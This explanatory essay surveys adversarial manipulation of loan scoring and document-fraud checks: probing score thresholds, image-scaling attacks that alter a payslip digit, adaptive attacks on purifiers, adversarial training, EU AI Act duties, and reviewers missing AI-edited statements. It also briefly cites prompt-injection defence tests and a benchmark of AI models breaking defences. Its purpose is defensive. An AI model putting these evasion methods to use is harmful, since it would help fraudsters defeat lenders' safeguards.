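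Schwab and Kriebel tried two defences. Adversarial training made the model more robust without making its predictions worse. Topic modelling, which replaces the text with a summary of the subjects it covers, gave a more stable and interpretable result. That makes sense, since replacing a word with a synonym shouldn't change what a paragraph is about. In their economic analysis, robust models also reduced mispricing of loans, though neither defence can establish whether the borrower's story is true.

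*Explaining to defend* (Straus, Andreev and colleagues, 2026; first published in 2025) studies neural networks that predict default on peer-to-peer loans. Adversarial training helped these networks under attack but made them slightly less accurate on honest data. The researchers therefore kept two models and added a switch that sends suspicious applications to the robust one. The switch relies on SHAP values, which divide a model's output among its input fields. For a linear model, each field's share is its weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the average. Suppose the average applicant in the toy example has a debt ratio of 0.30 and an income of 0.45. Ana's debt ratio then adds 3.0 × 0.05 = 0.15 to her log-odds, and her low income adds 2.0 × 0.15 = 0.30.

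On unaltered data, the switch raised the ROC AUC by 0.0541 compared with adversarial training alone. Robustness under attack stayed the same, which suggests that the switch detected nearly all the altered applications, probably because the attacks left an unusual pattern of SHAP values. A plausible lie leaves no such pattern, because a false income of 3,080 euros produces exactly the same SHAP values as a true one.

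### Tree models and limited attempts

Many lenders score applicants with large collections of decision trees. Each tree applies a series of tests, such as whether income exceeds 2,400 euros, and the model adds up the results. The score changes only at these cut-offs, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and LowProFool cannot use it to choose which figures to change. An attacker instead looks for changes that cross a cut-off. Raising an income from 2,390 to 2,410 euros may change the score noticeably, while adding another 200 euros may not change it at all.

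Tree models block one method of attack but are still vulnerable. *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (2025) notes that researchers have demonstrated attacks on the tree models common in finance. A student project, *Security and Robustness of Automated Credit Decision Algorithms*, compared XGBoost, a popular tree method, with logistic regression. XGBoost predicted better, but its decisions changed significantly more often under attack. Retraining on attacked examples reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. Lenders can also constrain a model so that a higher income never raises the estimated risk and more missed payments never lower it. This rules out attacks such as reporting an extra missed payment to get approved, but it does not stop applicants from benefiting by overstating their income.

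An outsider usually knows neither the trees nor the weights, but when the data is a table with few fields, they can find out what gets approved in far fewer queries than the 10,000 used on the toy detector. Suppose an attacker wants to know the lowest income that gets Ana approved, somewhere between 2,310 and 7,700 euros. By trying the midpoint of the remaining range each time, the attacker can narrow it to a range about 42 euros wide in seven attempts.

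A lender that compares applications would notice seven under one name, but it would have no names to compare if its web page gave instant quotes without asking for one. The attacker could also train a substitute model on public loan data and hope that inputs that fool it also fool the lender's model. Ballet and colleagues expect this to work if the lender's model answers a minimum number of queries.

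At least one person has reportedly done this by hand. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) cites a 2015 Bloomberg report about a lender that scored people by how they used their phones and had not published its scoring rule. A fraudster spent several months studying the lender's approvals with 30 SIM cards, then took $30,000 in one day and disappeared.

### Lying, gaming and real improvement

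Three applicants can improve the same score and deserve different treatment. Here is how each might look in Ana's case:

| What Ana does | Effect on her ability to repay | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Claims an income of 2,870 euros | None | Confirm the income |
| Joins a relative's well-run card account | Little or none | Give that signal less weight |
| Uses savings to clear a loan that costs her 270 euros a month | Probably better | Approve her |

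Clearing the loan would cut her debt ratio to 0.23 and her estimated risk to just under 25%, so it works as well as the lie. The row of numbers doesn't show the difference between the two. If she cleared the loan with money borrowed from her brother and told nobody, the lender would see the same row, but she would still be in debt.

Joining the card account is gaming, a word that *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) uses for tactics that break no rule but give an unintended advantage. Its example is a school that admits children partly by the number of books at home, which does correlate with success in school. Parents who find out can fill an attic with books that nobody reads. The number of books is only a proxy, and it stops predicting success once parents have a reason to change it.

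### Scoring rules that anticipate gaming

Hardt and colleagues describe the problem as a game with two players. The first, called Jury, publishes a rule f that accepts (+1) or rejects (−1). The second, Contestant, sees the rule and may change the true features x to y at a cost c(x, y), choosing the y that maximises

f(y) − c(x, y)

Going from rejection to acceptance is worth 2 to Contestant, so Contestant changes x only if the change costs less than 2. Jury wants the decision to be right for the original x, so Jury has to choose a rule that still works after everybody has responded to it.

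Suppose a lender should approve people who earn at least 2,500 euros, and applicants find it worthwhile to overstate their income by up to 300 euros. If the lender publishes a minimum of 2,500, people who earn 2,200 will get loans. If it publishes 2,800, only people who earn at least 2,500 can qualify, but this works only if everybody exaggerates. An honest applicant who earns 2,600 is refused. That may be tolerable when the gaming is legal, but a lender that set its income minimum this way would require qualified applicants who earn less than 2,800 to lie to get a loan.

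Hardt and colleagues prove that a computer can efficiently find a nearly optimal rule when costs have a simple form, such as when the cost of a state doesn't depend on how a person reached it. With arbitrary costs the problem is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient method. On spam data from a Brazilian social network, their method beat a standard classifier even when people gamed the system only a little.

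Lenders seldom know how hard it is for people to change the behaviour that a credit score relies on, so Björkegren and colleagues measured it. They recruited 1,557 people in Nairobi and installed an app that recorded how they used their phones, much as digital lenders in Kenya do. Regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so the app paid people according to predictions about them, such as whether they had a high income. In some weeks it paid for a single behaviour, such as 12 shillings for each incoming call, so that the researchers could measure how much people would change it.

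Their model assumes that the cost of a change grows with its square. If a person naturally does something x₀ times a week, the rule pays β each time, and the cost parameter is c, the best response is

x* = x₀ + β/c

Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) list more than 60 behaviours in their online appendix. The estimated cost parameter c, in US cents, was 0.035 for sending texts and 0.48 for making calls, so a reward of half a cent would produce about 14 extra texts but only one extra call. Changing the average length of calls by a second had a cost parameter above three million, which means that people hardly responded to the reward.

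If everybody sent 14 extra texts, the lender could subtract 14 and lose no information. The damage arises because some people can change their behaviour more easily than others, and the most capable tenth found it at least twice as easy as the least capable tenth. The researchers' "strategy-robust" rule accounts for these differences by fitting its weights to how people are expected to behave after they respond to it. For predicting income, it cut the weight on outgoing texts from −0.395 to −0.107 and left the weight on outgoing calls nearly the same.

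They then tested both kinds of rule on the participants. Some people learned only what the app was trying to guess, while others saw the full formula and a calculator. Disclosure raised the standard rule's prediction error by 23%, from $3.78 to $4.64. The strategy-robust rule's error under full disclosure was $4.13, 9.3% above the standard rule's error when its formula was hidden.

The advantage is statistically clear across all the predicted traits together, but not for income alone. Phone use predicted income very weakly, explaining about 3% of the variation, and participants in the experiment could not default. The result therefore supports the method more than it supports a particular figure for lenders.

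The method does not distinguish gaming from improvement either. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), an earlier version of the study, says that its model leaves out changes that actually improve the outcome, like a student who "games" a test by studying. If a lender applied the method carelessly, it could reduce the weight on debt because people pay off debts when told it helps, and so stop rewarding repayment that the lender should want.

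### What to tell a refused applicant

*NLP and Text Data in Credit* explains that US lenders must give a reason when they refuse credit. EU data protection law entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of automated decisions. A common proposal is to also give the applicant a counterfactual explanation, which describes the smallest change that would have reversed the decision. Ana's might be "you would have been approved with an income of 2,870 euros".

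A counterfactual explanation shows a rejected applicant what change would have led to approval, so an attacker can use it to decide what to falsify. The explanation and the attack both come from searching for the easiest plausible change that crosses the threshold, and they differ in whether the applicant actually makes the change or only reports it. The Kenyan experiment suggests that such information helps people manipulate a score. When participants saw the rule, their average behaviour moved in the rewarded direction in 75.4% of the comparisons, against 38.5% when they didn't, although many of the shifts were too small to distinguish from chance.

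A refusal letter reveals much less than the formula and calculator in Nairobi. Telling Ana that her income was too low barely helps a liar, since everybody knows that lenders prefer high incomes. Telling her the exact income she needed would help more, because a liar could then overstate income by the smallest and least suspicious amount, but this is of little use if the lender confirms incomes with the employer. The danger is greatest for fields that affect the score and that nobody verifies, and those fields are a weakness whether or not the lender explains its decisions.

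Honest applicants need the explanation when they are refused credit. A document reader may have misread Ana's 2,310 euros as 1,310, or the credit bureau may have given her somebody else's missed payments. Without it, she can't correct the error or challenge a decision that rests on something unlawful. If the refusal was right, she needs to know that paying off a loan would help more than waiting a year.

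Lenders can meet most of these needs at little risk by stating the figures they used. If the lender writes "We assessed you on a monthly income of 1,310 euros", the applicant can spot the misreading at once, while a dishonest applicant learns only what he entered himself. The lender can then focus its advice on steps that really lower the risk and that it can confirm, such as paying off a particular debt. It should also keep a record of what it told each applicant. If Ana learns that she needed 2,870 euros and reports 2,875 the following week, she may have had a pay rise, but the lender should give priority to confirming her income.

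Keeping the rules secret would not remove the problem, because rules leak and outsiders can infer them from decisions, as Hardt and colleagues point out. The fraudster with 30 SIM cards had no explanation to work from, so refusing to explain decisions would hardly have slowed him down, and it would have hurt the lender's honest customers.

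## Cleaning inputs and training models on manipulated examples

Keeping a scoring rule secret protects it only for a while, so most research has tried to make models harder to fool. Input normalisation converts each image or text to a standard form before a model reads it, in the hope of removing an attacker's changes. Adversarial training instead trains the model on manipulated examples with their correct labels. Both methods stop some attacks, but usually fewer than the first published tests suggest.

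### What cleaning removes from an image

When software shrinks a page by averaging, each new pixel is the mean of a block of old ones. Averaging nearly removes a disturbance that alternates between lighter and darker pixels, but keeps one that brightens the whole block. This is probably why the watermarks that Han and colleagues optimised for several sizes withstood shrinking better than those optimised for one. JPEG recompression similarly discards faint, fine detail and keeps broader changes.

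Reducing the colour depth means rounding each pixel to one of a few brightness levels. With eight levels instead of 256, neighbouring levels are about 36 steps apart, so a pixel already at one of those levels, such as pure white, has to change by about 18 steps before it rounds differently. On a clean white page, rounding therefore erases a change of 8/255, the limit Pintore and colleagues used against Pix2Struct, but not the 32/255 they used against Donut. The soft grey edges of printed characters are less protected because some of those pixels already lie close to a rounding boundary.

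Rounding protects a photograph much less, because brightness varies everywhere in it. If the forger from the earlier example moves every pixel by two steps to defeat the toy detector, about one pixel in 18 crosses a rounding boundary and jumps by 36 steps. The average change is therefore still two steps, and the score still rises by about 0.78. A forger who knew about the rounding could change only the pixels that cross a boundary.

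Generative purification is more drastic. A diffusion model first adds random noise η to the image x:

xₐ = √a · x + √(1 − a) · η

The model then removes the noise step by step and draws a plausible image in its place, ideally one without the disturbance. With a = 0.9, the noise has a typical size of 0.32 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, about 40 times the size of a 2/255 disturbance.

On a payslip, the same process could change a digit. A diffusion model produces plausible images, and a net pay of 2,810 euros is as plausible as one of 2,310. *Keep It Real* (2025) found that purification could change images considerably and cause a classifier to mislabel photographs it had previously got right. A lender would have to test a purifier on small print before using it on income figures.

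### Why the forgery detector needs the original file

Cleaning cannot tell an attacker's faint pattern from the faint patterns that reveal an edit.

| Cleaning step | What it weakens | Evidence of forgery it may destroy |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinking | Patterns that alternate from pixel to pixel | Small edits, camera noise, the position of old JPEG blocks |
| Recompression | Faint, fine detail | Mismatched JPEG blocks |
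| Fewer brightness levels | Small changes to plain areas | Scanner noise and colour errors around characters |
| Purification | Many small disturbances | Most traces in the pixels, because a model redraws the page |
| Turning a PDF into an image | Invisible characters and unusual encodings | Earlier versions, fonts, metadata and digital signatures |

Purification can also create false evidence of forgery. Nebioglu and colleagues found that a detector may flag genuine pictures that a generator has only rebuilt. A lender that purified every document before checking it for forgery might therefore accuse most of its honest applicants.

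The lender should therefore store the file exactly as it arrived, give that original to the forgery detector, and make a cleaned copy for the document reader. The detector will still be exposed to any changes a forger made to fool it. Running the detector on both versions and reviewing documents whose scores differ widely might help, though cleaning will also change the scores of some genuine documents.

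### Cleaning names and other text

Unicode normalisation gives equivalent characters the same encoding. For example, the "í" in "Ruíz" can be stored as one character or as a plain "i" followed by a separate accent. Broader forms of normalisation also turn the wide digits used in East Asian text into ordinary ones. But normalisation doesn't change a Cyrillic "а" into the Latin "a" it resembles, because they are different letters. Catching look-alikes requires the separate mapping that the Unicode Consortium describes.

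That mapping is for comparing strings and shouldn't replace the stored text. It treats the digit 0 as a letter O and the digit 1 as a lower-case L, so an income of 2310 would become "23lO". Saving only the cleaned name would also erase evidence of possible manipulation, since a single Cyrillic letter in an otherwise Latin name is hard to type by accident.

Neither step affects rewording or hidden instructions.

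### Attacks on the resizing step

Resizing can also introduce a vulnerability that the model itself does not have. *Decamouflage* (2020) lists nine popular image models that all required a small input of a fixed size, so software had to shrink most pictures first. Some scaling methods read only a few of the original pixels. If a method shrinks a page from 4,000 pixels wide to 1,000 by keeping one pixel from each 4 by 4 block, it ignores 15 of every 16 pixels.

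An attacker who knows which pixels the software keeps can change only those. *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* (2020) describes the aim as finding a change Δ to a source image S so that the result still looks like S at full size but matches a different image T after scaling. The attacker looks for the Δ that minimises

‖Δ‖², with scale(S + Δ) ≈ T

On Ana's payslip, S would show 2,310 and T would show 8,310. The attacker would have to alter one-sixteenth of the pixels where the two digits differ, and the change would look like a faint tint at full size. The document reader would receive a crisp, black 8 and read it correctly. The attack would therefore work even against a model that no adversarial example could fool, as *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) points out.

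Downscaling attacks can deceive a careful reviewer too. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) warns that a person looking at the full-size picture sees something harmless, while the model receives a different image once the picture is downscaled. It also reports that the default settings of some common software were vulnerable. A reviewer investigating a disputed reading should look at the exact image the model received.

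Detection methods compare the shrunken picture with the original. The difference is obvious when an attacker swaps a sheep for a wolf, but a changed digit barely affects a comparison of whole pages. Prevention is easier, because area scaling averages all the pixels in each block, so one black pixel among 15 white ones produces a pixel that is 94% white. To get a black digit through, the attacker would have to blacken most of each block, which anyone could see.

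*Certified Interface Aliases* (2026) examines when preprocessing can turn two different images into exactly the same input for a vision-language model. No defence applied after preprocessing can tell the two images apart, because the model receives identical numbers for both.

### Attacks that take the defence into account

Researchers often tested a new defence with attacks designed for an undefended model. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows about the defence and plans for it. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks evaded ten early detection methods and, later, all 13 defences in a group published between 2018 and 2020. Between those two evaluations, researchers examined nine defences from a single 2018 conference, found that seven worked only by hiding the gradient, and got round all seven.

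Rounding shows how a defence can hide the gradient without removing the weakness. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the gradient through the rounding step is zero and the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) has no direction to follow. The test then reports a robust model. But the attacker can run the real rounding step and simply ignore it when computing the gradient. If g is the cleaning step and f the model, the attacker uses

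∇ₓL(f(g(x)), y) ≈ ∇ᵤL(f(u), y), at u = g(x)

This shortcut, known as backward pass differentiable approximation, works when the cleaned image stays close to the original. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that blurring and JPEG compression meet that condition, so the shortcut still works against them. If the cleaning step is random, the attacker can average the gradient over many runs.

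Diffusion purifiers resisted attacks for longer because they change an image too much for the shortcut to work, and because computing the true gradient through dozens of denoising steps takes a lot of memory. DiffPure, the original diffusion purifier, had a reported accuracy of 70.64% under attack on the small CIFAR-10 images, according to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025). *ADBM* (2024) later computed the full gradient, averaged it over repeated random runs on 512 images, and found an accuracy between 41% and 46%, depending on how the purifier removed the noise.

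Later attacks have reduced these figures further. In *Keep It Real*, 64 correctly classified images went through 100 rounds of projected gradient descent (PGD), and by a worst-case measure nine (14.1%) were still classified correctly. The measure is harsh because a random defence sometimes makes mistakes even without an attack. The successful experiment ran for two days on two graphics processors, which would probably cost a few hundred dollars to rent. That is much less than a loan of 15,000 euros, although an earlier attempt had used about 2,000 hours of processor time.

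*TARO* (2026) reports 0.0% accuracy for two standard diffusion purifiers under an attack called DiffBreak, which makes broad, smooth changes that resemble natural variation, so the purifiers are unlikely to remove them. The attack doesn't keep to the usual cap on changes to each pixel, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the 41% to 46%. *TARO* also proposes a purifier that did substantially better, but its own developers ran that test, and DiffPure also looked strong when its developers tested it.

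A plausible explanation for these declines is that purifiers had mostly been avoiding attacks through randomness and had little ability to remove a disturbance. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) reached this conclusion after giving the attacker the purifier's random choices in advance. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* also found that purifiers rarely restore the original image and usually smooth the disturbance into something else. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) computes exact gradients with less memory, so researchers should be able to test the next purifier properly sooner.

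All these experiments used photographs of objects, and most gave the attacker full knowledge of the system. Keeping the model secret helps, but an attacker who sees only its scores can also adapt. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) bypassed a defence that distorts the reported scores without changing the model's decision. A fraud-check vendor that reports slightly altered scores should not assume that its public trial version is safe.

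The evidence on visible patches is more mixed. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) found that adaptive attacks easily bypassed one defence, SAC, while another, PAD, held up. It attributes this partly to PAD's reliance on a complex model whose gradients are difficult to optimise against. DiffPure once had the same advantage, so I would treat PAD's result as provisional.

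Testing with attacks adapted to the defence matters for text too. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Google used three kinds of attack to test eight defences against hidden instructions. In 16 of the 24 combinations, the adapted attack did at least as well as one prepared without the defence. The unadapted attack did better in the other eight, so a thorough test should include both.

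Adapting an attack to a particular defence used to take a specialist. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tests whether AI models can do it. The models are asked to break published defences and produce 1,000 altered images for each. Coding agents have improved a lot since then, so lenders shouldn't count on a shortage of skilled attackers. They should ask vendors whether their testers attacked the complete system, including the cleaning step, and whether the testers designed the attack after seeing the defence.

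### Randomised smoothing and its guarantee

Randomised smoothing comes with a proof, so a cleverer attack cannot overturn it. The software makes many copies of the input, adds different random noise to each, and returns the model's most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the model gives the winning answer with probability of at least p, no change smaller than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

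can alter the result. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve, and R limits the total size of the change, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixels.

Suppose σ is 0.25 and the toy forgery detector gives the same answer on 99% of noisy copies. Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33, so R is about 0.58. Changing all 10,000 pixels by 2/255 produces a change of total size √10,000 × 2/255, or about 0.78, which is larger than R and so falls outside the guarantee. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* reports that in practice, too, the guaranteed radius is typically smaller than changes nobody would notice. Running the model on many copies also takes a lot of computation.

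On documents, a larger radius could require the document reader to give the same answer for a 3 and an 8. An A4 page scanned at 200 dots per inch has about 3.9 million pixels. Changing every pixel by one brightness step would be invisible, but the change would have a total size of 7.7. Turning a small printed 3 into an 8 might mean blackening 40 white pixels, a change with a total size of only 6.3. A guarantee wide enough to cover the invisible change would therefore also cover the changed digit.

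The guarantee also covers only whether the answer stays the same, not whether it is correct. If the detector accepts a forgery, smoothing may guarantee that the detector keeps accepting it.

### Adversarial training as a contest

Adversarial training sets two searches against each other. The inner one looks for the change δ that hurts the current model most, and the outer one adjusts the model's weights θ to reduce that damage:

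min_θ E[ max L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ], with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

E is the average over the training examples. In practice, PGD finds an approximate worst case for each batch of examples, the software updates the weights, and the process repeats. With ten PGD steps, each update takes about eleven gradient computations instead of one.

For the toy detector, the inner search finds the forger's coordinated change. Training against that change shrinks weights that contribute little, because the attacker can exploit each one. But some of those weights carried useful information, which helps explain why Crawford and colleagues' hardened classifier was less accurate on unaltered pictures.

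Adversarial training has performed better in adaptive tests than most defences, but *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* lists serious limits: training large models this way takes a great deal of computation, and protection against one kind of input change does not carry over to another.

The inner search for manipulated examples has to be repeated whenever the model's weights change, because an attack that worked on the old model may not work on the new one. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Data with Attack Propagation* applies this to fraud data by attacking the new classifier on separate validation data after each update, stopping only when performance is stable. There is no standard method for tabular data. *TabularBench* (2024), which compares more than 200 evaluations, found that no way of adding artificial training data was best across all its tasks, and that some simple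 methods beat complex ones.

### A credit model that improved under attack

Niewzwaag and colleagues ran the most detailed recent test on loans, using 396,030 loans from the American platform Lending Club. They trained a logistic regression, a neural network and a transformer (an architecture better known from language models) to predict whether a borrower would repay. Their attacks could change only fields an applicant could plausibly alter, such as income and card balances.

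Three of the four attacks (FGSM, PGD and DeepFool) use gradients. The fourth, salt-and-pepper noise, randomly sets a tenth of the values to their minimum or maximum and swaps some categories. For each attack, the researchers trained a version of every model on 80% ordinary and 20% attacked applications. They also trained a version of every model on a mixture of attacks, then tested every version against every attack.

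The ROC AUC of the transformer was as follows. The PGD results were the same as those for FGSM to three decimal places.

| Training data | Unaltered | FGSM | DeepFool | Random corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary only | 0.905 | 0.868 | 0.856 | 0.864 |
| With FGSM | 0.901 | 0.980 | 0.894 | 0.858 |
| With DeepFool | 0.903 | 0.894 | 0.907 | 0.864 |
| With random corruption | 0.904 | 0.864 | 0.853 | 0.879 |
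| With a mixture | 0.903 | 0.979 | 0.917 | 0.875 |

Training on FGSM did not protect against random corruption, and the score was slightly lower than without that training. Niewzwaag and colleagues reasonably conclude that testing a defence against a single attack overstates its value, and they recommend the mixture.

The 0.980 is the most surprising result in the table because the model separated defaulters from good borrowers better after the attack than on honest data. An attack is supposed to make defaulters look like good borrowers, so this should happen only if the manipulation itself makes them identifiable.

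Niewzwaag and colleagues aimed the attacks at making defaulters look like borrowers who repay. When they attacked the ordinary transformer with FGSM, the share of defaulters it caught fell from 75.9% to 65.6%, while the share of repaying borrowers it classified correctly stayed at 84.0%, as it did under DeepFool. The attack seems to have altered only the defaulters' applications, so the alteration would have revealed the label. A model trained on such data can learn to detect the alteration, and Niewzwaag and colleagues say that it learns to recognise the shift.

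A real lender would not have this clue, because borrowers who later repay also exaggerate their incomes, and the lender does not know in advance who will default.

Niewzwaag and colleagues probably tested their hardened models on applications altered to fool the original model. They do not say that they recalculated the attacks for the hardened models, and their logistic regression results suggest that they did not. An FGSM attack calculated against a logistic regression model and aimed at a "repaid" answer always raises that model's estimated chance of repayment, so the model can only catch the same number of defaulters or fewer. But the version trained on FGSM caught 71.0% of defaulters before the attack and 86.8% after it.

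If so, the same shift that makes a borrower look safer to the original model makes them look riskier to the hardened logistic regression. At least one field that applicants can alter must therefore count in the opposite direction in the hardened model. An honest applicant could lose points for an improvement in that field, and an attacker who knew this could gain points by reporting a worse figure.

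The mixture has the same flaw, since its score of 0.979 under FGSM is also far above its score on unaltered data. The result for the transformer trained on DeepFool looks more believable because its scores are close, at 0.907 under that attack and 0.903 without it. Niewzwaag and colleagues see this as real hardening, and it may be, but only a new attack on the retrained model could show that.

The size of the attack is also hard to interpret. The researchers scaled each field from 0 to 1 and set the limit at ε = 0.1, so the attack could change a field by up to a tenth of its range. In the raw data, annual incomes run from zero to $8,706,582, so a tenth of the range is about $871,000. For card balances, a tenth of the range is about $174,000, while the median balance is $11,181. The researchers removed extreme values before scaling but do not state the cut-offs. If they had removed incomes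 above $250,000, for example, the limit would have been $25,000, still a large misstatement for a borrower with the median income of $64,000.

Even the AUC on unaltered Lending Club data needs checking. When the researchers repeated the experiment on loans from Prosper, another American platform, the AUC on unaltered data was only about 0.70. TabularBench warns that many prepared versions of the Lending Club data leak the answer into the training set. Nobody has shown that this version does, but the gap between the two scores is a reason to look for a leak. The suspicious pattern of higher scores under attack also reappeared on Prosper, where a neural network trained on FGSM examples scored 0.705 on unaltered data and 0.811 under attack.

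A lender repeating this test should run new attacks on the retrained model and simulate exaggeration by borrowers who repay, too. It should also limit how far each field can be changed, in money or percentage points, so that someone who knows lending can judge whether an applicant would dare to exaggerate that much.

### Why a good forgery survives both defences

Cleaning has to preserve what a person can read, or it would ruin genuine documents. If Ana replaces 2,310 with 8,310 on a payslip in matching type, the figure will still be 8,310 after resizing, recompression or rounding of pixel values. Adversarial training doesn't detect the forgery either, because it teaches a document reader to return the correct text despite small disturbances, and the text on the forged payslip is 8,310.

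A hardened forgery detector can do more, because it may still find traces of the edit when a forger has added a disturbance to hide them. But suppose Ana produces a new PDF with the payroll software her employer uses. The file could be identical to one her employer would issue if she really earned 8,310 euros, and any model, however well trained, gives identical files the same score.

### What EU law asks of credit scoring

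The EU's AI Act will legally require some of these systems to be robust. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk AI systems must achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lives, and their instructions must state how accurate they are. The Act also explicitly requires technical measures against adversarial examples where appropriate.

Article 15 sets no minimum score and leaves the Commission to encourage benchmarks and methods of measurement. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al.) identifies shortcomings in these provisions and a gap between their legal terms and the language of machine-learning research. The method of measurement matters because a developer could quote a figure like the 0.980 in good faith.

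The Act classes systems that assess a person's creditworthiness or set a credit score as high-risk, except those used to detect financial fraud, according to the text quoted in Glacis' *Annex III Classification*. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page gives the example of a score based on income and payment behaviour that supports a decision on consumer credit or a mortgage. A credit agency's score is covered even if a different company makes the decision, but a chatbot that only helps applicants fill in the form is not covered.

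According to Mondaq, the Commission's draft guidelines apply the fraud exception when a system's main purpose is detecting fraud. Systems for preventing money laundering are normally not high-risk either, unless they also assess creditworthiness. Ana's credit-scoring model would therefore be high-risk, but a separate forgery detector probably would not. Article 15 would then not cover the detector, which is the model forgers have most reason to attack, though a lender can still require the same tests in its contract with the vendor.

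It is less clear how the rules apply to a document reader. In its examples for public benefits, the Commission exempts some tools that only summarise information for an official who must review it. A lender would find it harder to argue for the same exemption if it sends the extracted income straight to the scoring model without anyone checking it.

None of these duties applies to credit scoring yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) cites delays in preparing technical standards as one reason for the changes. The Commission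 published its draft guidelines on 19 May 2026 and plans to adopt final ones by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy (2026), so the distinction between credit scoring and fraud detection could still change.

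## Human review, cross-checks and confirmation from the source

If Ana makes a fake payslip with the same payroll software that her employer uses, no examination of the file will expose it. The lender has to compare the payslip with other evidence or ask somebody who knows what she earns. Many lenders first have a person review the documents, but a recent experiment suggests that experienced loan staff notice little wrong with a careful forgery.

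### Three reviewers and 134 forged documents

In *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026) started with 47 genuine PDFs, including bank statements, payslips and tax forms, that banks, employers and other institutions had issued to one of the researchers. AI agents replaced the holder's name, address and identifying numbers with those of three invented applicants, producing 134 forged files. The agents left the layouts, amounts, dates and balances unchanged. The editing introduced some contradictions, such as an account number that differed between two parts of the same statement, and the researchers knowingly left these in.

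Three freelancers who had worked as underwriters or loan processors each reviewed one applicant's files. They had to mark every file as clear, suspicious or lacking information, and explain why. They did not know that anyone had altered the documents. Of their 132 judgements, 115 were "clear".

The researchers then compared each concern with the genuine original to see whether it related to something the editing had changed. It did in 14 judgements (10.6%), all of which rested on conflicting identifiers. In nine, the reviewer had noticed an account number that was inconsistent within a file. In three, a taxpayer number differed between forms, and in two, the account in a letter no longer matched the brokerage statement.

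| Contradiction available in the file | Judgements | Valid concerns | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within the file | 23 | 9 | 39.1% |
| Only with another file | 78 | 5 | 6.4% |
| None found | 31 | 0 | 0% |

When reviewers raised concerns about a document's appearance, they were never pointing to an actual edit. On seven savings statements, they thought that transactions looked cropped or that the background was inconsistent, but the bank's genuine statements look the same. They suspected three other files only because of genuine features, including an empty account and amounts below one dollar. The reviewers might therefore have flagged some genuine documents too, but the study included none, so their false-alarm rate could not be measured.

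A lender decides on a whole application, not on each file, and one valid concern among 45 files might be enough to stop it. The results therefore do not show that nine in ten forged applications get through. Fourteen concerns could have stopped all three applicants, but Ren and colleagues pooled the results and do not say how the concerns were divided among the reviewers.

The sample is tiny. The advertised task paid $25 or $30 for one to three hours, which allows at most about four minutes a file. A lender's own underwriter could also have phoned the employer. Most of the files without a contradiction were credit-card statements, so the type of document may explain part of the difference in the table. One person judged which concerns were valid, and the researchers are from Scam.ai, which develops fraud detection software. The study is more useful for showing which clues the reviewers used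 than for its 10.6% figure.

### Judging receipts by eye

People seem to do much better in *GPT4o-Receipt* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a study from the same company. Thirty people rated the realism of 935 AI-generated receipts and 300 genuine ones on a scale from 1 to 5. The genuine receipts averaged 4.47 and the generated ones 2.60. But the researchers never asked the raters whether a receipt was fake. They counted every score of 3 or less as a detection, which gives a detection rate of 77.0% and a false-alarm rate of 12.0%. Also counting scores of 4 would have raised the rates to 93.1% and 30.7%.

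Claude Sonnet 4, the best of five AI models, caught 97.2% of the generated receipts and flagged 7.0% of the genuine ones. Zhang and colleagues attribute its success to arithmetic errors in the generated receipts. The image generator produced plausible numbers without adding them up, so the items on a receipt might total $24.74 while the printed subtotal was $24.99. Claude reported a wrong sum on the same percentage of generated receipts as it caught.

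People may still be able to find such errors, because the participants were told to judge only appearance and spent a median of 14 seconds on each image. A model's report of wrong arithmetic does not prove there is an error. Grok 4 reported wrong sums on 96.0% of the generated receipts, but it also flagged 90.3% of the genuine ones as fake. Ordinary software that adds up the extracted figures would be cheaper and easier to trust, provided the document reader extracted them correctly.

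The kind of forgery probably explains why people did better on the receipts than on the loan documents. A generator had created each receipt from scratch, while the forged statements kept nearly all of a genuine page. ChannelNews' *AI Can Fake Receipts In Seconds But Can’t Detect Them, Researchers Warn* reports a study in which participants did no better than guessing when only a small part of a picture had been changed. They were right 50.1% of the time.

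Some practitioners are more confident. ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, quotes a contributor who has yet to see an AI-generated receipt that would fool them. This claim is hard to test because a receipt that did fool them would have gone unnoticed. Another contributor says, more usefully, that reviewers need time to think about what they are approving. In *Fraudsters can now fake a loan estimate with AI, attorney warns* (Sexton, 2026), Rebecca Seward of Ocrolus, which sells document analysis to mortgage lenders, says reviewers usually work long days in front of several screens, and she blames fatigue for missed edits.

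### Cross-checks and the consistent forgery

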